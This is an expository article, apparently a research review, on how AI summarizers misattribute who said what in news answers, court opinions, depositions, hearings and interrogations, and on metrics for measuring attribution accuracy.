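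During a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, the BBC quoted Sharon Graham, the general secretary of the union Unite, as saying that members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity changed this to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". The sum and the general complaint are the same, but "savage" is angrier than "drastic", and "mitigation" could mean something other than money, which matters in a pay dispute. The same answer included two other quotations, one from the union and one from the city council, that the BBC's evaluators could not find anywhere.

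A model can also repeat someone else's error. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as calling the US tariffs a "stupid trade war", but his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and Radio-Canada's evaluator thought the mistake probably came from them. A summarizer that works only from a transcript should be less likely to do this, although its training data may include press reports of a famous hearing.

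The EBU's toolkit also lists the reverse problem, in which a model uses someone's exact words without quotation marks. It also lists misleading descriptions of the speaker. For example, in an answer about Zelensky's clothes, Perplexity quoted a "commentator" without mentioning that he was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance.

### Error rates in summaries of chats

Ramnath and colleagues, at the University of Southern California and the bank Capital One, measured these errors in summaries of 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant, each 4 to 20 turns long. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the summaries, which were two to nine sentences long. Two experienced annotators checked each summary for every type of error, and the researchers settled the disagreements.

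They sorted the errors into two levels. Dialogue-level errors concern speakers and turns, while errors within a turn concern how the summary handles what was said in that turn. They gave four models the definitions and some examples and asked them to find the errors. The scores in this table are balanced accuracy, the average of two percentages: the share of faulty summaries a model caught and the share of clean ones it passed. Guessing gives about 50%.

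| Error type | What the summary does | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue level** | | | | | |
| Wrong turn sequence | Puts turns in the wrong order | 78% | 73% | 73% | 54% |
| Missed turn | Leaves out a whole turn | 83% | 60% | 64% | 55% |
| Speaker misattribution | Swaps or misidentifies speakers | 71% | 73% | 70% | 59% |
| Speaker identity bias | Assumes a speaker's gender, race or the like | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
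| Viewpoint distortion | Presents what someone said as true | 78% | 57% | 52% | 57% |
| **Within a turn** | | | | | |
| Wrong linking | Connects the wrong details | 69% | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| Changed meaning | Alters the sense of the words | 55% | 52% | 52% | 48% |
| Extrinsic conversation | Adds something nobody said | 63% | 65% | 62% | 50% |
| Extrinsic context | Adds an outside explanation | 73% | 73% | 64% | 64% |
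| Missed conversation | Leaves out any detail at all | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Viewpoint distortion occurred in 20.8% of the summaries, even though the prompt told the model to write in the active voice about the human and the assistant, which should have encouraged it to keep naming them. Whether the distortion counts as an error depends on how the summary is used. Ramnath and colleagues accept it where little is at stake, as in a chat about television shows, but not in a bank's record of a call with a client. A summary of a hearing is clearly closer to the bank's record.

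About 30% of the summaries left out at least one whole turn, usually from the middle of the conversation, and 73% left out some detail, which is hardly a fault in a summary. More worryingly, 70% misstated or invented something, not counting viewpoint distortion. Each type of error usually affected only one sentence, so most of a faulty summary could still be accurate.

Ramnath and colleagues report that 24% of summaries had a dialogue-level error. Missed turns alone affected more than 24%, so this category can't include them and probably covers misattributed speakers and turns in the wrong order. At most about a quarter of the summaries therefore attributed something to the wrong speaker. Even a much lower rate would be poor for conversations in which two parties with fixed labels simply take turns.

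The four model judges were much better at finding a misattributed speaker than a changed meaning. All four performed close to chance on changed meaning, and the researchers suspect that the models tolerate changes that strict human annotators don't. This is a serious gap for hearings, because changes in meaning include questions that a summary turns into statements.

Even with the better scores, an auditor would still have a lot of work to do. GPT-5 scored 78% on detecting viewpoint distortion, which affected 40 of the 192 summaries. If it was equally accurate on summaries with and without the distortion, it caught about 31 of the 40 and wrongly flagged about 33 of the other 152, so more than half of the summaries it flagged did not have the distortion.

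Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on that error when the researchers scored single sentences (76%) than whole summaries (57%), probably because one flagged sentence was enough to mark a summary as faulty, so false alarms added up. Someone using such a judge on a long summary should therefore look at the sentences it flags rather than its overall verdict. Newer models have replaced GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and may judge better.

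These rates don't carry over directly to political or legal proceedings. One open-weight model wrote all the summaries, nobody in the chats was trying to discredit anyone else, and an assistant seldom reports what a third person said. A hearing has dozens of speakers and layers of reported speech, so there are many more chances to misattribute statements. Its speakers might be easier to tell apart than "Human" and "Assistant", though, because they have distinctive names and roles.

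### Quotes and opinions in news answers

The EBU study is much larger and tested products the public was using at the time. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and some added questions of their own. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o by default and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity did not let free users choose a model. Journalists graded more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages. The main results come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions and count only significant problems, meaning those that could materially mislead a user.

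| Problem | Share of answers | Range across broadcasters |
|---|---|---|
| Any significant problem | 45% | 26–67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14–51% |
| Accuracy, including quotes | 20% | 8–40% |
| Missing context | 14% | 4–24% |
| Direct quotes (1,053 answers that contained any) | 12% | 2–25% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1–17% |

Gemini accounts for much of the headline result. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, often because it named a broadcaster as its source but linked to something else or gave no link. Across the other three assistants, about 18% of answers had significant sourcing problems, and about 34% had a significant problem of any kind.

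The 12% figure for direct quotes is the most relevant to hearings. Among answers that contained quotes, the share with a significant problem ranged from 4% for Copilot, which quoted least, to 20% for Gemini. The journalists checked both the wording and the speaker, so the 12% combines invented and altered quotations with genuine ones credited to the wrong person. It also counts answers rather than quotations, so an answer with one bad quote out of five counts the same as one whose only quote is wrong.

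The 6% for opinion presented as fact can't be compared directly with the 20.8% for viewpoint distortion in the chats, because they measure different things. Ramnath and colleagues got the 20.8% by counting every summary with at least one sentence that distorted a viewpoint, however harmlessly. The EBU's journalists counted only serious cases and divided by all answers, including those to questions that hardly involve opinions, such as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Their rate must have been higher among answers that reported somebody's opinion. The journalists may also have differed in strictness, which the EBU gives as one possible reason for the wide range across broadcasters.

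AI assistants seem to be improving quickly. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with significant problems in separating opinion from fact fell from 12% in December 2024 to 3% about six months later. The comparison is rough because the questions changed and the BBC moved from paid to free versions of some assistants.

The assistants were answering news questions rather than summarizing transcripts, so they had to search the web first. Many of their errors came from old or irrelevant pages, which can't happen when a user supplies the full transcript of a hearing. But in the articles they found, a journalist had usually already worked out who said what, while an assistant summarizing a raw transcript has to do that itself. In one answer, about what China exports, Copilot cited an article based on a Czech radio debate between two people with opposing views, but reported only one of those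 views.

When the results came out, the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the figures from October 2025, which suggests no later round had appeared by then.

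## Attribution in court records and testimony

In court, a speaker's role also determines the legal effect of a statement. Suppose a motorist whose car was damaged on the cracked bridge sues the state agency. Her lawyer's argument that the agency knew about the crack in March is not evidence, but an engineer's testimony to that effect is, and only the judge's ruling settles the matter. Lawyers mark these differences with verbs such as "argued," "testified" and "ruled."

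| Who makes the statement | Accurate verb | What it counts for |
|---|---|---|
| A party, in a complaint or other pleading | alleges | A claim the party still has to prove |
| A lawyer, in a speech or brief | argues | A view of the evidence or the law, but not evidence |
| A lawyer, questioning a witness | asks, suggests | Nothing without the answer |
| A witness under oath | testifies | Evidence, which the judge or jury may disbelieve |
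| A judge or jury, on a disputed fact | finds | Settles the fact for that case, barring an appeal |
| A court, on a point of law | holds | Decides the case and may bind lower courts |
| A judge who disagrees with the majority | dissents | No binding force |

A defendant who admits a fact in a pleading usually can't dispute it later, so the other side no longer has to prove it. Remarks that a judge's decision didn't depend on, which lawyers call dicta, don't bind other courts.

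The verbs in the table name different things people do by speaking, which philosophers of language call speech acts. An objection fails when a judge says "overruled", but not when a lawyer says the judge should overrule it. A summary can therefore get the content of a statement right and still mislead readers by changing "alleged" to "found".

### A four-line cross-examination

At the trial, the motorist's lawyer cross-examines one of the agency's engineers.

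| Line | Speaker | Words | What the line adds to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lawyer | "You saw the crack on 9 March, didn't you?" | Nothing |
| 2 | Engineer | "No. I was on leave that week." | She didn't see the crack that day and was on leave |
| 3 | Lawyer | "But you had already read the contractor's warning?" | Nothing |
| 4 | Engineer | "Yes." | She had read the warning before 9 March |

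American judges routinely tell juries that lawyers' questions are not evidence. A question matters only because it gives meaning to the answer. In line 4 the engineer adopts the lawyer's words, so an accurate summary has to attribute the statement to her even though only he said it. In line 2 she rejects his words, so the summary has to attribute the suggestion to him and the denial to her.

No simple rule about questions gets both right. A summarizer that treats leading questions as statements would report that "the engineer testified that she saw the crack on 9 March and had read the contractor's warning". The second half is correct, but the first half turns a suggestion she denied into her own testimony. A summarizer that ignores the lawyer's lines avoids this error but loses the warning, because "yes" means nothing by itself. A correct version would be:

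> The engineer denied seeing the crack on 9 March and said she was on leave that week. She testified that she had already read the contractor's warning.

If the motorist's lawyer relied on the faulty sentence in a motion, the agency could point to line 2. It would be worse if the agency's own lawyer read only the summary and settled the case because of testimony that nobody gave.

Negative questions are harder still. If the lawyer asks "You never read the warning, did you?" and the engineer answers "Yes", she could mean that she read it or that the lawyer is right. A careful lawyer would ask again. If this one doesn't, the summary should keep the ambiguity.

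The transcript may also contain answers that don't count as evidence. A judge who strikes an answer after an objection tells the jury to disregard it, but the answer stays in the transcript. Depositions usually take place without a judge, so the witness normally answers despite the objection and a judge rules on it later, if at all. A summary that omits the objection makes the testimony look more clearly admissible than it is.

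### When a research tool confuses the court with a litigant

The best-documented examples of AI confusing legal roles come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which tested three tools that lawyers use to find and summarize case law: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. All three use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software retrieves documents from a database and a language model uses them to write the answer. For comparison, the researchers also tested GPT-4 without a database.

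The team, most of them at Stanford, preregistered the test by filing their 202 questions and their plan in advance, so they couldn't choose questions that they already knew would make the tools fail. They ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

To check the grading, another person graded 48 of the answers without seeing the earlier grades. The two sets of grades matched on 85.4% of these answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

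| Tool, as of spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% |

These rates are out of date. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool before the study was published in a journal, and newer models have long since replaced GPT-4. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to contain an error.

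The rates cover every kind of hallucination, and the researchers didn't count confusion between legal roles separately. They printed ten of Westlaw's errors with explanations. In five of them, the tool either credited a court with someone else's position or reported a ruling that a higher or larger court had overturned. The researchers chose the ten as illustrations, so the proportion may not hold for all the errors.

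| Case | Westlaw's answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bragg v. Linden Research (2007) | The court recognized users' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the game Second Life. | The defendant, which ran the game, had announced that it would recognize them. The court was describing the announcement. |
| United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock (2023) | The court recognized a federal sentencing statute as unconstitutional. | The defendant argued this, and the court rejected the argument. |
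| Chizmar v. Mackie (1995) | Alaska's Supreme Court said patients should not recover for purely emotional harm from a misdiagnosis. | The trial court had ruled this way. The Supreme Court reversed it. |
| Doo v. Packwood (1968) | A ban on running a grocery store in a building was potentially unenforceable. | The trial court had found it unenforceable. The appeal court reversed that finding. |
| Washington Legal Foundation v. Legal Foundation of Washington | The Ninth Circuit held that using the interest on clients' pooled funds for charity was automatically a taking of property. | A panel of the Ninth Circuit held this. A larger bench of the same court overruled it. |

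The Bragg answer is an embedded speech error, in which the judge, like the committee member quoting an inspector, was reporting someone else's words. Court opinions contain a lot of embedded speech because judges normally set out the facts, each side's arguments and the ruling below before deciding. They often do this at length and without repeating "the defendant contends" in every sentence. A passage that restates the losing argument may match a lawyer's search better than the short passage that rejects it. This would explain the Winter Rose and Chizmar answers, although outsiders couldn't see which passages the tool had used.

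The last row shows that even a correct name may not identify the speaker. "The Ninth Circuit held" was accurate when the panel issued its decision, but it became misleading when the larger bench overruled the panel. An accurate attribution in case law therefore needs the date of the decision and the level of the court as well as the court's name.

The tools also attributed opinions to the wrong judge. When asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI offered a real case that Judge Brinkema had decided. In a trial run before the main test, the researchers asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg dissented in Obergefell, the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on same-sex marriage. She had joined the majority, but the tool responded as if she had dissented. The reasons it gave were about imports of copyrighted works and apparently came from her dissent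 in another case.

### Legal tests from 2026

Newer tests often check whether a cited case exists, which is easier than checking whether the court said what is attributed to it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) used 92 requests for legal documents to test eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with the GPT-4o of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, the newest model in the test.

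A citation counted as false only if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference number. The Bragg answer would have passed, because Bragg is a real case. The 6.57% figure is also a share of citations, while the Stanford figures are shares of answers, so comparing the two studies can't show whether tools confuse courts with litigants less often now than in 2024.

The same researchers tested whether AI could catch errors of substance. They planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and added 300 statements of cases' main holdings that older models had written from memory. They checked those 300 by hand and found only 42 correct. GPT-5, working as an agent with search tools, caught 83.2% of the citations that misrepresented a case. But judging from its overall scores, only about 41% of its warnings were correct, so a lawyer would still have to read the cases.

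Other 2026 benchmarks grade the source and the content separately. *HalluHard* (2026) uses a model judge to check whether a legal authority exists and then whether it fully supports the description of it. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), for Chinese law, separates invented sources from real sources that don't fit the claim. Either approach could catch the Bragg error, but only if the grader identifies who is speaking within the opinion, because the words about full intellectual property protection do appear there.

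*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper that comes closer to the problem, argues that tests should grade how well the cited authority supports each important claim, because a dissent, a trial court's decision and a controlling statute can't support the same claims. Such a test would have to mark the Chizmar answer wrong even though the citation is real and a court once ruled that way.

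### Depositions

Summaries of depositions are harder to check than summaries of published opinions, because deposition transcripts are long and often stay in the lawyers' files. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) used nine public transcripts from civil cases that averaged about 3,760 lines, or roughly 150 pages at the usual 25 lines a page.

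Their prototype, built with the litigation software company Nextpoint, checks a summary one fact at a time. A language model first reads the deposition and lists the key facts, each with the page and line numbers where its support begins and ends. A second step compares the summary with this list and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing. The program also grades the summary's citations, and the user can click through to the testimony and decide what to change.

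One summary said that a "life insurance policy" was worth $10 million. The cited testimony gave the amount but didn't say that the policy was life insurance, so the program marked the citation as insufficient. A lawyer skimming for the number would probably have missed the unsupported detail.

The paper describes the design but gives no results from lawyers using it and no error rate for the list of facts. That list is the weak point for attribution, because if the model reads line 1 of the cross-examination as a fact ("the engineer saw the crack on 9 March"), a summary with the same mistake will pass and a correct summary will seem to have left something out. Requiring every citation to include the answer as well as the question would help, because a reader who clicked on it would see the "No".

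Page and line citations are useful only if they point to the right line, and older models were bad at this. *BLT* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested models on two clerical tasks using real deposition transcripts from federal courts: finding a line's number from its text, and copying out a line given its number. The later models in the table come from a 2024 update.

| Model | Find the number, 1–2 pages | Copy the line, 1–2 pages | Find the number, 120–140 pages | Copy the line, 120–140 pages |
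|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 88% | 9% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 84% | 53% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 80% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 32% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on the tasks | 100% | 99% | Not tested | Not tested |

Most of GPT-4's mistakes in finding the line number were off by one line. Such an error may matter more in a deposition than in a contract, because the line above an answer is often the question or the other lawyer's objection. One 15-line extract in the paper contains three objections, each just before an answer. When asked for line 7 of that extract, the second half of a question, GPT-4o returned line 6, the first half.

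GPT-4o copied the right line only one time in ten from the longest extracts, which were about as long as an ordinary deposition. All these models are out of date, and the fine-tuned model's near-perfect scores suggest that doing well on the short version of the task mostly takes training. Ordinary software can look up a numbered line without error. But Blair-Stanek and colleagues point out that a lawyer is more likely to ask for the passage that proves some point, which simple text matching can't find.

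### Interrogations

Police interviews raise a similar problem at an earlier stage, when a summary may influence whom the police question next. In *Controlled Attribute-Specific Summarization of Interrogative Dialogues*, Bhardwaj, Arora and Akhtar (2026) built CASPER, a system that writes separate summaries of the events, facts and people in each witness's account. Their data consist of 376 testimonies about 149 incidents such as thefts and murders. These are probably not real police interviews, because many of the stories read like film plots and the researchers rate their severity partly by how much they would distress "the average viewer".

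The prompt requires every summary to begin "According to the witness". This safeguard is sensible and easy to add, but it has the same weakness as the single "He stated that" in the Kansas minutes. The phrase also doesn't separate what the witness saw from what someone told the witness.

The second category's name, "factual details", weakens the safeguard. In the paper's opening example, a witness's claim that a man was a contract killer goes under this heading. An investigator who sees it there in a case file could easily forget that it is one person's accusation.

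CASPER uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, to write a draft. GPT-4o mini then criticizes the draft in the roles of a police officer, an inspector and a senior inspector, and the system revises it. One draft said that a customer care representative had told a taxi driver of his own death in an accident, when the representative had actually told the driver's passenger. Another said that the mistress of a house had entered an apartment and found herself unconscious, when the person who entered was the maid, who was later accused of murder. The revised versions corrected both errors.

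In an analysis of 120 samples, 18% of CASPER's summaries contained at least one error, compared with 34% for a GPT-4o baseline. The paper reports rates of confusion about who was who of 4% for CASPER and 8% for the baseline. It defines these figures as shares of all errors, but they are too small to add up to 100%, so they are more likely shares of summaries. If so, 4% of the 120 samples is about five summaries.

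These results are weak evidence about cross-examination. In the testimony that the researchers print in full, the interrogator asks open questions, such as what was in the package, which contain hardly any claims for a summarizer to misattribute. The witnesses also do most of the talking, with turns of about 35 words to the interrogator's 11. A cross-examining lawyer often puts long suggestions to a witness who answers in a word or two.

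### Errors in filings and court orders

Most of the known incidents in court involve case law. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson combined their own search with other public collections and found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. Other filings misrepresent real cases. In Jakes v. Youngblood, a defamation case in Pennsylvania, a defence lawyer wrote in a May 2025 brief that a state appeal court had "emphasized" that plaintiffs must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement, but the decision he cited contains no such passage.

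Misreported testimony may be more common than lists of AI errors in court filings suggest. Anyone can look up a published decision, but often only the parties have the transcript of a deposition, and they may correct an error without telling anyone else.

Two federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025 after errors of attribution came to light, and both later confirmed that their staff had used AI. One of them, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a suit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025) excerpts a letter in which the defence lawyers said that his opinion misstated the outcomes of three earlier cases. The opinion reported that the motions to dismiss had been denied when the courts had granted them, which made the cases appear to support his decision.

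Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes* (2025) reported that the opinion also attributed quotes to decisions that didn't contain them and credited CorMedix with two statements that nobody alleged the company had made. The mistake about CorMedix is especially serious in a securities suit because shareholders usually claim that a company's statements misled them. At this stage the judge has to decide whether the statements described in the complaint could support a claim, so an invented quote changes the accusation being judged.

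Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, and that his chambers had issued an early draft by mistake. He withdrew the draft the day after the defence wrote to him. By then it had been public for three weeks, and shareholders in a related case had cited it as persuasive.

The other case is closer to summarization. On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. Wingate (2025) later explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity "to synthesize publicly available information on the docket", the court's file of documents in the case. His chambers then issued the draft order without the usual review.

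The order named parties who weren't in the case and misquoted the law it was blocking, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. It also relied on sworn declarations from four people, but the state's lawyers said no such declarations were in the record, Magnolia Tribune reported. One passage said a university had told its faculty not to discuss gender theory or certain interpretations of history. Neither the complaint nor the evidence supported this, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*.

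Neither judge's letter distinguishes the AI tool's errors from those of the person using it. Wingate blamed a lapse in human oversight, and both judges said that the drafts had not gone through the normal checks. In each case, the lawyers who pointed out the errors represented the side that had lost the ruling, so they had good reason to read it closely. A summary that a law firm or a committee keeps for its own use may never be read by anyone with a similar reason to check it.

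The consequences in Mississippi lasted more than a year. In August 2026, the federal appeals court told the lawyers to prepare to argue whether the case should move to another judge, according to News From The States. The state's lawyer supported the move and cited the AI-drafted order as one reason, Star Herald reported.

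## Metrics for attribution accuracy

Researchers usually score summaries with software. The oldest scores compare the whole summary with a source or reference text. They change little when a summary swaps two speakers' positions, because the swapped version still contains the right words about the right topics. Methods that check each speaker or claim separately catch swaps better, but they rely on language models that also make mistakes.

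The word "attribution" can mislead readers looking up this research, because many papers use it to mean linking a summary sentence to the passages that support it, whoever said them. *Where did you get that?* (2025), for example, asked annotators whether three source sentences supported a summary statement fully, partly or not at all. "Member B called the delay 'indefensible'" might pass such a test merely because the word occurs in her speaking turn.

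### Word overlap and embedding similarity

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a debate among three speakers about office spending. John strongly supports a proposal to spend more on doughnuts, Paul thinks it is a waste of money, and Ringo would rather spend the money on pastries. They scored four summaries of this debate.

| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole summary | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
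|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions reversed | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The paraphrase ranks last on both whole-summary scores, although it is the only one of the three altered summaries that wouldn't mislead anyone.

ROUGE counts shared words or runs of words. ROUGE-2 uses pairs of neighbouring words, and its basic form is:

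ROUGE-2 = word pairs found in both texts / word pairs in the reference text

Suppose the reference is "John supports the proposal. Paul opposes it." and a summary reads "Paul supports the proposal. John opposes it." All seven words match, so ROUGE-1, which counts single words, gives a perfect score of 1. Three of the six pairs of adjacent words also match ("supports the", "the proposal" and "opposes it"), so ROUGE-2, which counts these pairs, gives 0.5. The accurate summary "John is in favour. Paul is against" shares no pairs with the reference, so its ROUGE-2 score is 0. In longer sentences, a swap lowers ROUGE-2 even less, because changing a name affects only the pairs that contain it.

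BERTScore was designed to be fairer to paraphrases. It uses embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents words in their context. Words with similar meanings get similar lists, so "supports" can match "favour". The software pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and takes two averages:

precision = average similarity of each summary word to its closest source word

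recall = average similarity of each source word to its closest summary word

The usual BERTScore is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A reversed summary scores well because John, Paul, the support and the waste of money all appear in the source and can be matched. The embeddings also reflect neighbouring words, which is probably why the reversal lowered the score at all, but the drop was only 0.07, compared with 0.17 for the paraphrase.

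### Reconstructing each speaker's contribution

To make the score depend on who said what, Cunningham and colleagues added a step before the comparison:

1. A language model receives the finished summary and the name of one speaker, but not the transcript.
2. It writes out the issues, positions, arguments and proposals that the summary attributes to that speaker.
3. Software compares this reconstruction with the speaker's original speech, using BERTScore.
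4. The process repeats for every speech, and the software averages the scores.

If the summary attributes Paul's opinion to John, the reconstruction for John will match his speech poorly. If the summary never mentions Ringo, there is nothing to reconstruct and he scores zero.

In the last column of the table, the reversal drops to 0.50 and now ranks last, as it should. But the paraphrase still gets only 0.56, so a score in the low 0.50s could mean either that a summary has misrepresented two people or that it has used its own words.

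Individual speakers' scores should be more informative than the average. The 0.51 for the summary without Ringo is almost exactly two-thirds of 0.77, which is what we'd expect if he scored zero and the others kept their scores. If Ringo kept his score in the reversed summary, John and Paul must have averaged about 0.37, well below the paraphrase.

In a real debate, the same error would barely change the average. The European Parliament debates that Cunningham and colleagues used had about 25 speeches each, so reversing two speakers would lower the average by only about 0.03 if their scores fell as much as John's and Paul's did, while a change of style could lower everyone's score. The metric is therefore better for comparing groups of speakers across many debates, as the researchers did, than for deciding whether to publish a particular summary. Paraphrasing matters less in such comparisons,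 provided that the model paraphrases every group about equally.

BERTScore's precision and recall also separate two kinds of bias. Low recall for a group means that the summary includes little of what its members said (omission bias). Low precision means that the summary attributes statements to them that their speeches don't support (misrepresentation bias). When a summary leaves out a speaker entirely, the reconstruction is empty. Standard software gives an empty reconstruction a precision of 0, but the researchers changed this to 1 because a summary that never mentions a speaker contains nothing false about them. This is sensible, but it lets a model raise its precision by leaving speakers out, so precision is meaningful only alongside recall.

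The researchers validated the reconstruction step in two ways. First, to test whether the choice of model mattered, they had four models (Mistral 7B, Phi-4, Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7) reconstruct 147 speeches from seven summaries. The correlation between the resulting scores was at least 0.74 for every pair of models and highest (0.86) between Claude and Qwen3, the model used in the main experiments. Second, three expert annotators checked what Qwen3 had extracted for 30 speakers. They judged the extractions 96% accurate, or 97.5% by majority vote, and pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on average.

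These checks show that a model can reliably find what a summary says about a speaker. The researchers didn't test whether the final score matches human judgments of the summary's fairness to that speaker. The comparison with the original speech is still the weak point. A summary could report a long speech almost perfectly but write "opposes" where the speaker said "supports". Nearly every word would match well, and even the wrong verb might, since the two words occur in similar contexts. The doughnut example is easier to detect because it swaps complete opinions.

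### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two passages and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Scoring software typically uses the transcript as the first passage and each summary sentence in turn as the second. In principle, this should catch a swap, because the debate doesn't imply that John opposes doughnuts, even if the two texts share many words.

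Long transcripts make this harder because many entailment models can read only a few hundred words at a time. The software has to split a hearing into pieces, and a piece may contain someone's words without the name that came at the start of the turn. Without that name, "I strongly support the proposal" does not imply that John supports it. It is still unknown how often these models catch swapped speakers in real hearings.

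This kind of entailment check can't find omissions either, because it tests only the sentences in the summary. It can be reversed to test whether the summary implies a given fact from the source, but Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) found in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that this didn't work well. They made 80 pairs of meeting summaries in which one version omitted a detail such as a reason, number or qualification. An entailment model was the best of the eight existing or adapted methods they tried, with an AUROC of 0.640. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random faulty summary as more suspect than a random sound one, so guessing gives 0.5.

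Their own method alters the source instead. If a transcript says that nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well, the software changes this to two thirds. It then calculates how much less probable the same summary has become according to a language model:

change = average log-probability of the summary's words given the original transcript − the same average given the altered transcript

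A summary that reports the three quarters should become much less probable, while the probability of one that omits the figure should hardly change. Using up to three different replacements for each fact, the method reached an AUROC of 0.764 to 0.825 with four open-weight models. But part of this score came from sensitivity to wording. When the researchers used a single replacement and subtracted the effect of harmless rephrasing, the AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. Someone also has to choose in advance which facts to test.

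None of those facts concerned who had spoken, but an auditor could adapt the idea by swapping John's and Paul's names throughout the transcript and recalculating the probability of the summary. If the summary became more probable, it would probably have attributed each man's words to the other. If the probability hardly changed, the summary might not distinguish between them at all. This test would be easy to run with open-weight models, but closed services often don't provide the probabilities it needs.

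### Scoring one claim at a time

An evaluator can split the summary into attributed claims and check each one against the transcript, instead of comparing whole texts. Each claim has four parts that can be wrong independently: the speaker, the speech act (whether the person asserted, asked, alleged or ruled), the content, and the polarity (whether the person affirmed or denied it). On the first day of the invented bridge hearing, Member A asked whether the agency had known about the crack in March, and the witness answered that it learned of it in May. Here are four faulty claims about that day.

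| Claim in the summary | Speaker | Speech act | Content | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member B said the agency learned of the crack in May. | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Member A stated that the agency knew in March. | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| The witness said the agency learned of the crack in June. | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| The witness said the agency knew in March. | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |

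A claim counts as correct only if all four parts are right. Recording each part separately shows what kind of mistake a summarizer tends to make, which a single similarity score can't show.

Splitting a summary into claims is error-prone. Fact-checking programs often reduce a sentence to the bare fact, which would turn "the witness said the agency learned of the crack in May" into a claim about the crack. For hearings, the claim needs to keep the attribution. The instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) treat "X says Y" as a checkable fact about what X said, even when Y is speculation. *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026), which tracks how claims change as AI agents discuss the news, also keeps attribution, negation and uncertainty whenever they affect the meaning. Its scoring counts "Officials said P" as support for the claim that officials said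 P, but not for P itself.

A claim must also make sense on its own. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) requires that each extracted claim follow from the text and keep the meaning it had in context. "She denied it" must therefore be rewritten as something like "the engineer denied seeing the crack on 9 March". If the program resolves "she" to the wrong person, it adds a misattribution that was not in the summary.

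*Attributable by Construction* (2026) points out that there is no agreed size for a claim. Suppose a summary says that the engineer denied seeing the crack and was on leave that week, and only the denial is right. The sentence scores 0 out of 1 if it is counted as one claim, and 1 out of 2 if it is counted as two. Auditors who want to compare summarizers should use the same program and instructions to split all the summaries into claims.

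*Attributable by Construction* also describes a useful safeguard in which the system stores a verbatim quote from the source next to each claim and checks the two separately. Ordinary software can search for an exact quote, whereas a model may be wrong about where it found something. In a hearing, the software could then read the speaker's name from the transcript at that point. Passages where the speaker reports someone else's words would still need closer checking.

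With the claims checked, two formulas summarize the result:

attribution precision = correct attributed claims / all attributed claims in the summary

attribution recall = important source statements that the summary reports and credits correctly / all important source statements

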